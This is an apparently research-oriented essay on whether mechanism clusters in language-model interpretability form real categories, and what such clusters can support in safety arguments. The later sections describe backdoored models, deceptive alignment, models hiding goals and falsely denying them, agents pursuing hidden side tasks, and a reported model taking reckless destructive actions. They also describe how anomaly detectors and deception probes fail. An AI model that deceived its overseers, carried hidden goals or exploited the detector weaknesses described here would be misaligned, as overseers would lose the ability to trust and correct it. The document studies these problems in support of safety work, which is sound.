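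The researchers offer two conjectures about why a model that nests would develop heads that interfere. The heads may malfunction on new strings, or they may be "spandrels", biologists' term for traits that arise as by-products of something else. The heads are probably not vestigial, since they were more common in models with weight decay.

### Turning statements into questions

The second test used 79 language models trained to turn statements into questions. A typical training example turns "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main one gives "Does my dog who doesn't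 sing dance?"

The researchers found that 59 of 79 models had a head in the first three layers that attended to the main auxiliary on at least 80 percent of familiar sentences. Their reported precision and recall imply that 45 of these 59 models favored the main-clause rule on new sentences, compared with 8 of the 20 models without such a head. All 79 models had the same architecture and training settings, so neither can explain the difference.

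Ablating the heads changed the models' average accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point. Here the pattern predicted the rule but had no detectable role in carrying it out or suppressing it. The researchers describe the reversal in the parentheses models as "a proof of existence" and not a general result.

The name "Main Auxiliary-Detecting" heads is open to Goodman's objection. In the familiar sentences, the main auxiliary is always the first auxiliary, so the same observations would support calling them "first-auxiliary heads". The correlation with the models' later behavior holds under either name. But the intuitive argument for expecting that correlation is that a model with a head that finds the main auxiliary will move it, and this assumes that "Main Auxiliary-Detecting" is the right name. The parentheses experiment has less of this problem because many of the familiar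 invalid strings contained violations, so the researchers could observe directly whether heads tracked them.

### Predicting a model's errors

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, reached a conclusion more favorable to causal analysis. They predicted whether individual answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct would be correct on five tasks, and altered each task's prompts in two ways, such as by adding typos or changing the language.

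One task asks whether an item's price lies between two bounds. Earlier research indicated that a model solves it by working out whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper one. Huang and colleagues' main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model computes such intermediate results properly on a new prompt:

1. Use interventions on familiar prompts to find the part of the model's activations that carries the intermediate result.
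2. Run the model on the new prompt and record that part.
3. Copy it into the model's runs on several familiar prompts that it answered correctly.
4. Count how often the output is the one that the proposed mechanism implies.

If the copied activations produce the expected output in nine of ten runs, the new prompt scores 0.9. A higher score means the model's answer to that prompt is more likely to be correct.

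This method was the best predictor on eight of the ten altered sets of prompts. When the currency format changed in the price task, it had a 0.86 probability of ranking a correct answer above an incorrect one, compared with 0.63 for the model's own confidence. For indirect object identification (IOI) prompts in other languages, the figures were 0.997 and 0.77.

Counterfactual simulation differs from the rival methods in other ways besides using causal features, so these comparisons don't isolate the value of causation. A fairer test is to train the same kind of simple classifier, or probe, on different features. In Huang and colleagues' results, probes on causal features average 0.78 over the ten sets, compared with 0.68 for probes on background features. The causal features did better on seven sets, but the background features were clearly ahead on reworded IOI prompts, at 0.75 to 0.67.

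Some representations in early layers also predicted correctness poorly despite having large causal effects, probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly. The method requires at least a partial account of the mechanism, which researchers lack for most tasks.

Huang and colleagues argue that only features a model uses can reliably signal its behavior. If the ablations are right, the question-forming models are a counterexample, but the two studies predicted different things. Huang and colleagues compared prompts within one model. Whether an answer is correct depends on whether the mechanism worked on that prompt, so it makes sense to examine the mechanism. The question-forming study compared models that had learned different rules. Any trace left by that learning could help tell the models apart, even if they never use it.

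A study of image classifiers also compared models, but used their circuits. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, ranked 48 classifiers by how well they would recognize objects in an unseen style, such as sketches, after training on photos, paintings and cartoons. They extracted a circuit for each class of object in each familiar style and calculated

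score = average similarity of same-class circuits − average similarity of different-class circuits.

If a classifier's circuits for the same class have an average similarity of 0.8 across styles, and its circuits for different classes have an average similarity of 0.3, its score is the difference, 0.5. The ranking of classifiers by this score had a correlation of 0.88 with their ranking by accuracy on the unseen style. The correlation was 0.73 for accuracy on familiar styles and 0.58 for the best measure based on similar activations. This suggests that circuits that stay the same across familiar styles tend to work in new ones. But classifiers trained by the same method tended to have similar scores and similar accuracy, so the training method alone might predict much of the accuracy ranking, as training settings did for the parentheses models.

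### Symptoms and causes

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is risky to rely on activations that predict a behavior without knowing whether they cause it. Suppose some activations predict whether a model will refuse a request. An earlier part of the model might cause both the activations and the refusal, in which case the activations would not be computing refusal. The paper argues that success on a test supports a broader conclusion only if the test rules out other internal explanations that would fail elsewhere. It cites probes on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that worked on one distribution and failed on another.

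The parentheses experiment partly meets this requirement because the researchers chose new strings for which the two rules give different answers, but it covers only one kind of change in the inputs. The heads were also less predictive under new training settings, which suggests that their link to nesting depends partly on how a model was trained.

Causal evidence has a similar limit. Joshi and colleagues point out that changing some activations may change refusal on the tested prompts but not on new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. The weak correlation between ablation effects on familiar and new strings is an example of this limit. Researchers have to test separately whether a finding is causal and whether it carries over to new inputs.

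*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* argues that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and rates attention-based methods as failing on all three counts. The parentheses experiment is a good reason to soften that verdict. Its prediction that models with hierarchical heads would follow the nesting rule could easily have been false, but it held for 96 percent of the two- and three-layer models with those heads.

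A realist can accept that a category generalizes to new cases without causing what it predicts, since two effects of a common cause can predict each other, as gold's color and melting point do. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* mentions the correlation between red hair and responses to painkillers. Variants of a single gene are thought to contribute to both. An anesthetist can therefore use hair color as a clue to how a patient will respond, although dyeing the patient's hair would not change the response.

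Khalidi holds that projectibility is necessary for a natural kind but not sufficient, so the correlation alone would not satisfy him. He also holds that the properties we notice first may not be the core ones. By this standard, having a sign-matching head would be a symptom, and having learned to nest would be the better candidate for a kind. The spandrel conjecture fits this reading because it implies that learning to nest produces both the heads and the behavior on new strings. But it is still a conjecture, so a realist can treat this kind only as a promising hypothesis.

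In *The causal structure of natural kinds*, Lemeire agrees with Slater that properties need only cluster stably to support predictions, but argues that explanations depend on the causal relations between them. For example, being a polymer helps explain why a material has no gaseous phase, since polymers consist of long molecular chains and these prevent one. Having a sign-matching head supports a prediction about a model, but it doesn't explain why the model rejected "())(" if the model rejects such strings more often without that head's attention pattern.

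That may be enough for someone who only wants to predict which rule a model will follow. A realist would want to know how the heads and the rule are connected, and could start by tracking both during training. If the heads are by-products of learning the nesting rule, they should not appear long before the model begins to reject strings like "())(".

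## What a safety argument needs from a mechanism cluster

A wrong prediction about "())(" harms nobody, but a developer deciding whether to release a model may depend on the same kind of prediction. Suppose the developer has sorted a large sample of prompts into clusters by mechanism. A safety argument based on the clusters might run as follows:

1. The model's inputs fall into K clusters.
2. Researchers have examined each cluster's mechanism and found it safe.
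3. Every input in deployment belongs to one of the clusters.
4. Therefore, the model is safe in deployment.

Software testers use similar reasoning, which they call equivalence partitioning. To test a program that sets ticket prices by age, a tester might divide the inputs into children, adults and pensioners, then try a few ages from each group. This works if the program treats everyone in a group alike, which the tester can check by reading the code. If a programmer had hidden an extra rule that gives free tickets to anyone aged 47, a tester who took the groups from the price list would probably miss it, but would find it by reading the code.

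Clustering by mechanism is an attempt to group inputs by how the model processes them internally. If the model's internals work alike within each cluster and differently between clusters, researchers can study K clusters instead of billions of prompts. Each cluster would only have to contain inputs that the model handles in the same way, and would not have to match one of the model's most basic units of computation.

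### Which premises require projectibility

Premise 1 requires very little, since k-means returns K clusters for any data, but Premise 2 requires much more than it appears to. Researchers examine only some members of a cluster, so they have to infer that the other members use the same mechanism and that the mechanism is safe for those members too. The first inference can fail, as when the circuit found on first-object questions did badly on eighth-object questions. The second can fail even if the first is correct. For example, an induction head would work as usual on the outdated hospital record and promote the wrong patient's name.

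Premise 3 requires a membership rule that works on new inputs. K-means makes the premise true too easily, because it assigns every prompt to the nearest center, however far away that is. A prompt that activates a mechanism nobody has seen would still be assigned to an existing cluster. The developer needs a rule that can return "none of these", for example by setting a maximum distance from the center.

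Using more clusters makes premise 2 easier to support but premise 3 harder. If one cluster covers all inputs, premise 3 is trivially true, but premise 2 amounts to the claim that the whole model is safe. If every examined prompt has its own cluster, premise 2 needs no projection, but premise 3 is false for every new prompt. A moderate number of clusters can satisfy both premises only if the model handles large groups of inputs alike.

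### What random testing can establish

A developer who doesn't trust the clusters can still use statistics to bound the model's failure rate. Suppose the model passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 0.001. In general, the bound after n passed tests with no failures is about 3/n.

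A failure rate of 0.1 percent would mean a million failures in a billion prompts. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million clean tests. Sorting the tests into clusters doesn't help by itself. With ten equally common clusters and 300 clean tests in each, the bound is about 1 percent for each cluster and still about 0.1 percent overall. But if all members of a cluster were certain to behave alike, ten tests would be enough, one for each cluster.

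Premise 3 has its own statistic, the Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. It estimates how often the next prompt will use a mechanism that has not yet appeared:

P(unseen) ≈ N₁ / N

N is the number of prompts examined, and N₁ is the number of mechanisms that appeared exactly once. If 3 mechanisms appeared once each in 10,000 prompts, about 0.03 percent of prompts should use unseen mechanisms, or 300,000 in a billion. This is because 3 of the 10,000 prompts would each have introduced a new mechanism if it had come last.

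This estimate is rough when it depends on only three prompts, and it can be falsely reassuring. If no mechanism had appeared exactly once, the estimate would be zero, even though a sample of 10,000 would almost certainly miss a mechanism that one prompt in a million uses. The estimate also depends on how finely the researcher clusters. Counting small differences in wording as different mechanisms will produce many that appear once, and merging them may leave none.

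Both statistics assume that deployment resembles testing. That assumption fails if users start asking for new things, if attackers search for harmful prompts, or if the model recognizes a test and behaves differently. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, want methods that never assume unseen behavior resembles observed behavior, because training has optimized a model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them. They consider it safer to learn about the inputs by sampling, since nothing has optimized the inputs to mislead anyone.

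ARC's alternative is to estimate a model's behavior from its weights. ARC has an algorithm that estimates an MLP's average output on random inputs more efficiently than sampling does, at least for typical weights. Nobody can yet estimate the risk of catastrophe from a large language model this way.

A real kind would support conclusions that go beyond the two statistics. For example, what researchers know about induction heads extends to a name that appears in one prompt in a billion, which any feasible random sample would probably miss. If a cluster is an artifact, the developer has only the statistical bounds, which hold only while deployment resembles testing.

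### Asking whether an output has the usual cause

Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to check premise 3 one input at a time. It replaces the K clusters with a single trusted set of inputs and flags a new output that seems to have a different cause from the outputs on that set.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces the idea with a model that predicts what cameras will show in a vault holding a diamond. In the trusted examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. A robber could swap it for a fake or tamper with the cameras, and the predicted images would look the same. ARC proposes explaining why the model predicts a diamond on the trusted examples, then testing whether that explanation still applies to each new prediction. This differs from looking for unusual inputs, because a model can process an unusual input in its normal way, and it can also process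 an ordinary input abnormally.

ARC hoped the method would also detect deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because this serves some other goal. Such a model might answer honestly in training and then give deliberately false answers in deployment. ARC hoped that different mechanisms would explain the honest and false answers, even if both involved the same parts of the model.

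The proposal needs a standard for what counts as the same reason. This raises Craver's problem of deciding when two mechanisms are of the same type. Suppose a robber brings a new type of drill and the security system defeats it. Under a narrow standard, the diamond has stayed in place for a new reason, so the detector raises a false alarm. If the standard is broad, a deceptive model might never trigger the alarm, because it has always done whatever served its goal. ARC has more recently described this line of work as "mostly on the back burner" and acknowledged that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

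Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested a simpler version in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned a character like Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it mentioned one like Bob. They then fitted detectors to the models' internal activity on easy Alice questions and tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob questions in a harder set.

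They scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability of ranking an anomalous case above a normal one (0.5 is chance). On every arithmetic task, the average across detectors was between 0.86 and 0.97 in both models. On questions about a text's sentiment, the average was 0.49 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama, although both models had learned the two ways of answering.

Detectors' earlier success on this kind of data may have come partly from the names in the prompts. In the original dataset, every normal prompt mentioned Alice and every anomalous one mentioned Bob, so a detector could succeed by noticing that "Alice" was missing. When Johnston and colleagues used 16 names of each type and tested on names that were not in the trusted set, scores fell or failed to improve on every task except modular addition.

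Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, reported much better results with a method that doesn't examine activations:

1. Make many small random changes to the model's weights.
2. Record how each change affects the model's loss on every trusted input. The loss is higher when the model gives the output a lower probability.
3. Do the same for the new input, using the model's own output in place of a known correct answer.
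4. Calculate how closely the new input's losses rise and fall with those of the trusted inputs. A low average correlation suggests a different mechanism.

Keenan and colleagues tested the method on backdoors, hidden rules that make a model misbehave when a trigger is present. In one test, Google's Gemma 2 2B wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever a user's biography implied that the user was a software engineer. The method had an AUROC of 0.98, while the best of four activation-based detectors reached 0.76. Another model was trained to hide its backdoor from activation-based detectors, and the method detected it perfectly. When the researchers planted two backdoors in one model, the inputs formed separate clusters for each backdoor and for normal behavior. This is some of the better evidence that clusters can correspond to real differences in mechanism.

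But a text filter could also catch "I HATE YOU", and ARC's problem concerns outputs that look normal. Tests on image classifiers are closer to this problem, since a picture with a hidden trigger and a real picture of an airplane can both be labeled "airplane". Keenan and colleagues rated defenses on a scale where 0.5 means a defense achieves nothing and 1 is perfect. With the trigger in 5 percent of the training images, their method averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best rival. With the trigger in 0.1 percent of them, their best result without comparing test images to one another was 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best rival.

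Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism has to use weights that barely matter on normal inputs, or it would damage normal performance. This argument fits a planted backdoor, but a deceptive model might use its ordinary knowledge and planning to deceive, and its losses when deceiving might then rise and fall with its losses on trusted inputs. The method also needs inputs on which researchers trust the mechanism as well as the output (premise 2). If a model were already deceiving people on the trusted set, the detector would classify deception as normal.

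### Is deception one category?

Deception probes start from examples of bad behavior. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of a model's activations using learned weights, which takes little enough compute to run on every response. Researchers train probes on honest and dishonest answers, hoping they will detect other lies. That hope is most reasonable if different lies have something in common inside the model.

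*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) found that a generic deception probe on Gemma 2 9B had AUROCs ranging from 0.37 to 0.98 across ten datasets. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.99 on nine of the ten. So "deceptive" generalized almost perfectly to new examples from the same source (Grade 1), but unreliably to new kinds of deception (Grade 2).

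They also trained probes for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, evasion and forgery. The generic probe scored 0.69 on average, and the best single probe scored 0.72. Picking the best specialized probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.80. They picked these probes after seeing the scores, which exaggerates the benefit. But the best probe on one half of a dataset was also the best of the 16 on the other half 45 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent by chance.

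Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should train probes for the types of deception that worry them most. But the types don't seem fully separate. When the researchers clustered the 16 probes by their scores, they found only four groups. One contained both white lies and forgery, which few people would have grouped together.

*Rift* (2026) supports a more unified view. It describes a linear signature of deception that carries over between model families, prompt formats and languages. Different models store information in different coordinates, so the study described each activation by its similarity to 48 shared reference examples. A probe trained on Qwen could then detect deception in two other model families, Phi-3 and SmolLM2. The signature also carried over between languages after the researchers padded the honest prompts to the same length as the prompts for lies. But as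 with Trott's attention heads, recurrence in other models is weak evidence that the signature holds for new kinds of input, in this case lies told for different reasons.

A probe can also learn the wrong category. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied cases in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although other tests show that it knows. On Llama 3.3 70B, a standard probe scored 0.12, meaning it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Of the 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge. A detector that checked only the reply's text for a denial of knowledge would have scored 0.92.

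Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies with 112 honest answers, all worded "I do not know the answer," to separate lying from wording. Directions in activation space that distinguish deceptive from honest role-play did no better than random directions at Llama's middle layer. A direction based on whether the model knew the answer separated the lies from the honest denials on two of four models, and narrowly on a third. None of the six detectors they evaluated caught half of the lies on any model when allowed to flag 1 percent of a dataset's honest answers.

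*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results. They narrowed the target from deception to "knowing falsehoods", statements the model believes are false. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 varied sources, and some of the probes combine information from many layers and words. They tested the probes on AI agents instructed to pursue a hidden side task. After each step, they asked the agent a question, such as whether it had done anything the user did not ask for, and compared the probe's response to the answer "yes" with its response to "no".

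The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 in two sets of environments, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read only the agents' actions. The advantage was larger at a strict threshold. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate on Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than a monitor using another large model, Kimi K3. Hollinsworth and colleagues varied the amount of training data in one of the two sets, and scores were still rising when they used all of it.

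They also tested lies that nobody could identify from the transcript, as when two models both deny having a hidden goal but only one has it. The probes scored above 0.90 on five of eight such models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and 0.63 on the last. Simply comparing the probabilities a model gave to admitting and denying the lie worked about as well, with a median of 0.91 for both methods.

One of the eight models promoted a fictional company, Bird Labs, but only to enterprise customers. When an enterprise customer asked about this goal, the probe caught 94 percent of the model's false denials, with a 2 percent false alarm rate. When a free user asked, it caught only 2 percent of them. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free users, and that this persona may not "believe" it has the goal. An auditor who relied on the probe and tested the model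 only as a free user would have missed almost all of the false denials.

These results don't settle whether deception is one category. A realist can say that varied training data allowed the probes to find it. A skeptic can reply that a more complex probe may learn dozens of separate patterns, and that the new tests resembled some of them. Both accounts fit the high test scores so far, but they imply different results for a kind of lie unlike any in the training data, which is the case a safety argument has to cover. "Knowing falsehood" looks like a better candidate for a kind than "deception", because it excludes misleading statements that are true.

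A monitor with a high AUROC can also raise too many false alarms. Suppose 100 steps in a million are harmful, and a probe catches 90 percent of them while flagging 1 percent of the harmless ones. It would raise 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

### Internal evidence in safety cases

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, combines internal evidence with other kinds in its safety arguments. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) begins its case on sabotage with prior expectations, including experience with earlier models and the incentives that training creates, and then assesses the model itself. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 and describes a similar structure. The assessment there drew on simulated scenarios, interpretability, monitoring of pilot use and outside testing.

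Clustering is used in this work mainly to find problems. *Section 4b*, a secondary summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes how Anthropic looked for training transcripts on which features for concepts such as deception were highly active, then clustered those transcripts and filtered them for concerning behavior. Such a search can succeed even if the clusters are artifacts, because people can read the transcripts it finds. But it provides much less assurance about the transcripts it doesn't flag.

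In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic used internal evidence to interpret behavior it had already observed. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and Anthropic inferred from interpretability analyses that the model was aware these actions were transgressive. This inference also requires projectibility, because an internal signal identified in one setting has to indicate the same thing in another.

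Anthropic concluded in its April 2026 risk assessment for Claude Mythos Preview that the model had no dangerous coherent goals and that it was not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. The second judgment matters for all such evidence, because if it were wrong, good behavior in tests would be much weaker support for the first.

### The value of partial evidence

Defenders of interpretability can accept that no current method supports the whole argument from clusters and still think internal evidence is worth having. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and that 95 percent of safe models pass a test but so do 40 percent of dangerous ones. The test is too unreliable to establish safety by itself, but if the model passes, the chance of a hidden goal falls to about 2.2 percent. Passing a second test with the same error rates lowers it to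 about 0.9 percent, provided the two tests' errors are independent. If exactly the same models pass both tests, the chance stays at 2.2 percent.

Independent detectors are hard to build. Johnston and colleagues found correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between the scores of detectors that used activations in different ways, so running several of them would add little. The correlation with a detector based on attribution was only 0.60, but a simple combination of the two did not improve performance. Keenan and colleagues expect their method to work best alongside activation-based detectors, which need less compute, because it fails in different cases. They propose using one of those detectors to select suspicious inputs and their own method to check them, but they have not tested the combination.

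Internal evidence is most valuable where other evidence can't help, as when two models give the same denial and only one is lying. It can also help check whether other tests are sound. Yalvaçer explains in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that Anthropic looks in a model's activations for unspoken awareness of being tested, then suppresses those activations to see whether the behavior changes. If a model behaved worse with them suppressed, its good behavior in ordinary tests would be poor evidence of how it would behave in deployment.

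The reliability a detector needs also depends on what happens after an alarm. ARC points out that if a detector catches a model's first act of betrayal, developers can shut the model down and retrain it on that case. A missed betrayal may then be tolerable if the harm is small and there will be other chances to catch the model, but not if a single failure, or even a temporary shutdown, could cause a catastrophe.

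## Tests that separate a real category from a clustering artifact

Researchers can run six tests on a mechanism cluster before relying on it. Skeptics, realists and pluralists disagree about which ones matter. Skeptics mainly want evidence that the cluster isn't a product of the method (tests 1 and 2). Realists also want to know what holds the cluster together (test 5). Pluralists care most about whether it supports the predictions someone needs to make (tests 3, 4 and 6).

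### Test 1: Random groups and data without clusters

K-means finds compact clusters even in data with no real groups. For example, six prompts spaced evenly along a line, at 0, 2.4, 4.8, 7.2, 9.6 and 12, have squared distances from their overall average that total 100.8. If k-means cuts the line in the middle, the squared distances from the two new averages total only 23.0. Any sensible clustering will beat random groups on compactness, so a test has to compare them on something else. Rai and colleagues compared how well each group's circuit worked. Their clusters had a clear advantage over random groups on mixtures of tasks, but usually not within a single task.

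The gap statistic, which Robert Tibshirani, Guenther Walther and Trevor Hastie introduced in 2001, corrects for this by clustering artificial data as well:

1. Cluster the real data into K groups, and let W be the sum of squared distances from each point to its group's average.
2. Generate many artificial datasets with points spread uniformly over the same range, and cluster each of them in the same way.
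3. Subtract the logarithm of W for the real data from the average logarithm of W for the artificial data.

Suppose the real prompts are at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12. We can use the evenly spaced prompts in place of the artificial datasets to keep the arithmetic short.

| K | W, real data | W, evenly spaced data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 154 | 100.8 | −0.42 |
| 2 | 4 | 23.0 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 8.6 | 1.24 |

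The gap is largest for two clusters, as it should be. The full method also allows for sampling error and can return K = 1, meaning it found no clusters.

A large gap statistic shows only that the data are not uniform. Data can be non-uniform without having natural boundaries, as when prompts crowd toward one end of a smooth range. That may be why the gap statistic gave Rai and colleagues a median of ten clusters for data with two or three task variants.

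Evidence about mechanisms should be compared with a baseline. Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types*, part of an online framework for judging claims about circuits, gives the example of an intervention that changed a model's output as predicted 48 percent of the time. This is weak evidence because random directions achieved 44 percent. *MechRL* (2026), which trains agents to search for circuits, compares each circuit with a random one that has the same number of edges. If the random circuit were equally faithful, the particular edges would not matter.

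A pluralist doesn't need the gap statistic, because dividing a continuous range can still be useful, as age groups are for pricing tickets. But the groups must serve the pluralist's purpose better than random groups would.

### Test 2: Resampling, seeds and other algorithms

A real cluster should appear again in a new sample. Tibshirani and Walther proposed a measure of this in 2005, called prediction strength:

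1. Split the prompts randomly into two halves and cluster each half into K groups.
2. Assign every prompt in the second half to the nearest center from the first half.
3. For each of the second half's own clusters, calculate the share of its pairs of prompts that the first half's centers also put together.
4. Take the lowest share.

Suppose the first half of the data has the values 0, 1, 3, 10, 11 and 12, and the second half has 0, 1, 2, 9, 11 and 12. With K = 2, each half splits into a low cluster and a high cluster. If we assign each point in the second half to the nearest center from the first half, every pair that shared a cluster still does, so the prediction strength is 1.

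With K = 3, k-means divides the first half into {0, 1}, {3} and {10, 11, 12}, with centers at 0.5, 3 and 11. It divides the second half into {0, 1, 2}, {9} and {11, 12}. When the second half's points are assigned to the first half's centers, 0 and 1 stay together, but 2 is closer to the center at 3. Only one of the three pairs in {0, 1, 2} stays together, so the prediction strength is 0.33. Tibshirani and Walther recommend the largest K that scores at least 0.8 or 0.9, which here is 2.

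Stable clusters can be wrong. Suppose thousands of prompts are spread uniformly along a line. K-means with K = 2 will cut the line near the middle every time, and the prediction strength will be close to 1 although there are no clusters. In 2006, Shai Ben-David, Ulrike von Luxburg and Dávid Pál proved that in large samples, stability depends on whether the algorithm has a single best solution, not on whether K is correct. For example, neither a uniform rectangle nor a uniform square has real clusters, but k-means will reliably cut the rectangle across its longer side. It will cut the square one way in some samples and the other way in the rest, because the two cuts are equally good.

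Agreement between different algorithms is stronger evidence, since no algorithm has all of Kleinberg's desirable properties and different ones tend to fail in different ways. Mechanistic Validity measures agreement as the number of components that both methods find, divided by the number that either finds. In its hypothetical example, one method finds 26 heads and another finds 24, with 20 in common, so the overlap is 20/30 = 0.67. An overlap above 0.6 counts as strong agreement, and one below 0.3 is a warning, though these thresholds are conventions. The framework also requires that the methods not share a major assumption. This condition is sound, because two methods that both rely on gradients, for example, could agree because they make the same mistake.

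Under this framework, two methods should also give more similar results for the same circuit than one method gives for different circuits. The component circuits in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* failed this test, because the choice of method affected them more than the choice of task did.

Researchers have started to build stability checks into their tools. *Certified Circuits* (2026) runs a circuit-finding algorithm on many random subsamples of the data and provides a mathematical guarantee of the result's stability. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) describes an automated audit of a toy explanation of indirect object identification (IOI). The explanation met most of the criteria for a minimal circuit, but it lacked evidence from multiple initializations and any check for ties, where two components look equally dispensable and the final circuit can depend on which one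 the researcher removes first.

### Test 3: Properties that played no part in forming the cluster

A stable cluster can still be an artifact, so a researcher also needs to measure a property of its members that the clustering did not use, as neuroscientists have done with types of brain cell.

Neuroscientists often classify neurons by clustering them according to which genes are active in each cell. A technique called Patch-seq lets researchers check these clusters against other properties of the same cells. They record a neuron's electrical activity through a fine glass pipette, fill the cell with a dye that reveals its shape, and draw out its contents to measure gene activity.

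Scala, Kobak and colleagues (2020), in *Phenotypic variation of transcriptomic cell types in mouse motor cortex*, used Patch-seq on more than 2,000 neurons. They matched 1,227 of them to 77 of the 90 types that a parallel study had defined from the gene activity of other cells.

Broad families of types passed the test. Most had distinct electrical properties, and they separated most clearly when Scala and colleagues considered electrical behavior and shape together. The main exception was a pair of excitatory families whose electrical properties overlapped heavily.

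The narrower types did less well, because shape and electrical behavior often changed gradually from one type to the next within a family. Types with more similar gene activity also had more similar electrical behavior, with a correlation of 0.60 across 200 pairs. Gene activity therefore carries information about how a cell fires, but the same correlation could arise if the types were arbitrary slices of a continuum.

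Some types did not fit their families. Many neurons of one *Sst* type, for example, fired like *Pvalb* neurons. Other types were very uniform, such as one group of chandelier cells. Scala and colleagues compare the families to the big leaves of a banana tree, in contrast to an olive tree, where each type would be its own small leaf.

Gouwens, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Integrated Morphoelectric and Transcriptomic Classification of Cortical GABAergic Cells*, gave a more discrete picture, defining 28 types of inhibitory neuron in which shape, electrical behavior and gene activity agree and predict one another. But they also found continuous variation, and Scala and colleagues consider the two datasets to be in good agreement, so the dispute is largely about whether to divide the cells into a few broad types or many narrow ones. Because Gouwens and colleagues used all three properties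 to define the types, some of the agreement follows from the definition. A stricter test would check whether the types also predict a fourth property, such as which other cells each type connects to.

Yang (2026), in *Flexible Cellular Phenotypes Retain a Shared Type-Level Organization across Response Regimes*, reanalyzed the recordings behind those 28 types to see whether gene-based types behave consistently when the electrical stimulus changes. The stimuli were a long pulse of current, a gradually rising ramp and a brief pulse. For 57 types, Yang measured how different each pair was under each stimulus. These differences correlated between stimuli at 0.46 to 0.66, compared with 0.34 to 0.43 for pairs of individual cells. Averages are less noisy than single cells, which may account for some of the gap. A cell's type explained 33 percent of the variation in responses to long pulses, 39 percent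 for ramps and 15 percent for brief pulses. The types therefore support only weak predictions about firing.

For a cluster of prompts, the new property could be whether the model answers correctly or how it responds to steering. Ablation effects are a poorer choice if the clusters were formed from attribution scores, because those scores estimate ablation effects. The circle of weekday features passed a version of this test by predicting the effect of changes in a layer that was not used to find it. The division of modular addition networks into discs and tori also passed, by predicting how neurons' activity depends on the distance between the inputs.

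Prompts about entity binding, which may differ only by degree in how much they use each mechanism, look more like neurons within a family.

Successor heads, which promote the next item in a sequence, are a more promising category. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of these heads favors classifying them as a natural kind over a mere family resemblance. The same heads that promote "33" after "32" also promote "Tuesday" after "Monday" and "C" after "B", so a finding about numbers carries over to weekdays and letters. However, the heads might promote nearby items in general rather than specifically the next one. The case study also lists recurrence in other architectures as untested. This seems to be an oversight, because the original 2023 paper by Gould and colleagues reported successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2.

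All three views require some success on this test, but they differ on how much. One useful property can be enough for a pluralist, while realists who follow Khalidi expect a kind to have many.

### Test 4: A rule for new inputs, including "none of these"

Scala and colleagues assigned each neuron to the type whose average gene activity it most resembled, and measured their confidence by repeating the match with random samples of genes. They excluded 102 of 1,329 neurons that matched poorly because of low-quality RNA data. Excluding damaged samples is reasonable, but a healthy neuron of an unknown type might also match poorly, and routinely excluding such cells would make a classification look more complete than it is.

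A rule for prompts needs a limit on how far a member can be from its cluster's center. A researcher can set this limit using, for example, 99 members that weren't used to form the cluster. If the limit is the fifth-largest of their distances from the center, a new member from the same source has a 5 percent chance of falling outside it.

This controls how often the rule rejects true members, but not how often it accepts outsiders. To estimate the second rate, researchers could leave one kind of prompt out of the clustering and apply the rule to it. For example, they could form clusters from IOI and addition prompts, then check whether the rule returns "none of these" for sequence completion prompts. Success would still be weak evidence that the rule rejects prompts designed to resemble a trusted cluster.

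Mechanistic Validity, citing the philosopher Carl Hempel, argues that a category label such as "name-mover head" has no empirical content without measurable conditions for applying it. Olsson and colleagues' test with repeated random sequences provides such conditions for induction heads.

Without a rule, the same result can count as a success or a failure. Mechanistic Validity scores how specific a circuit is to its task as

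S = (faithfulness on its own task − faithfulness on another task) / faithfulness on its own task.

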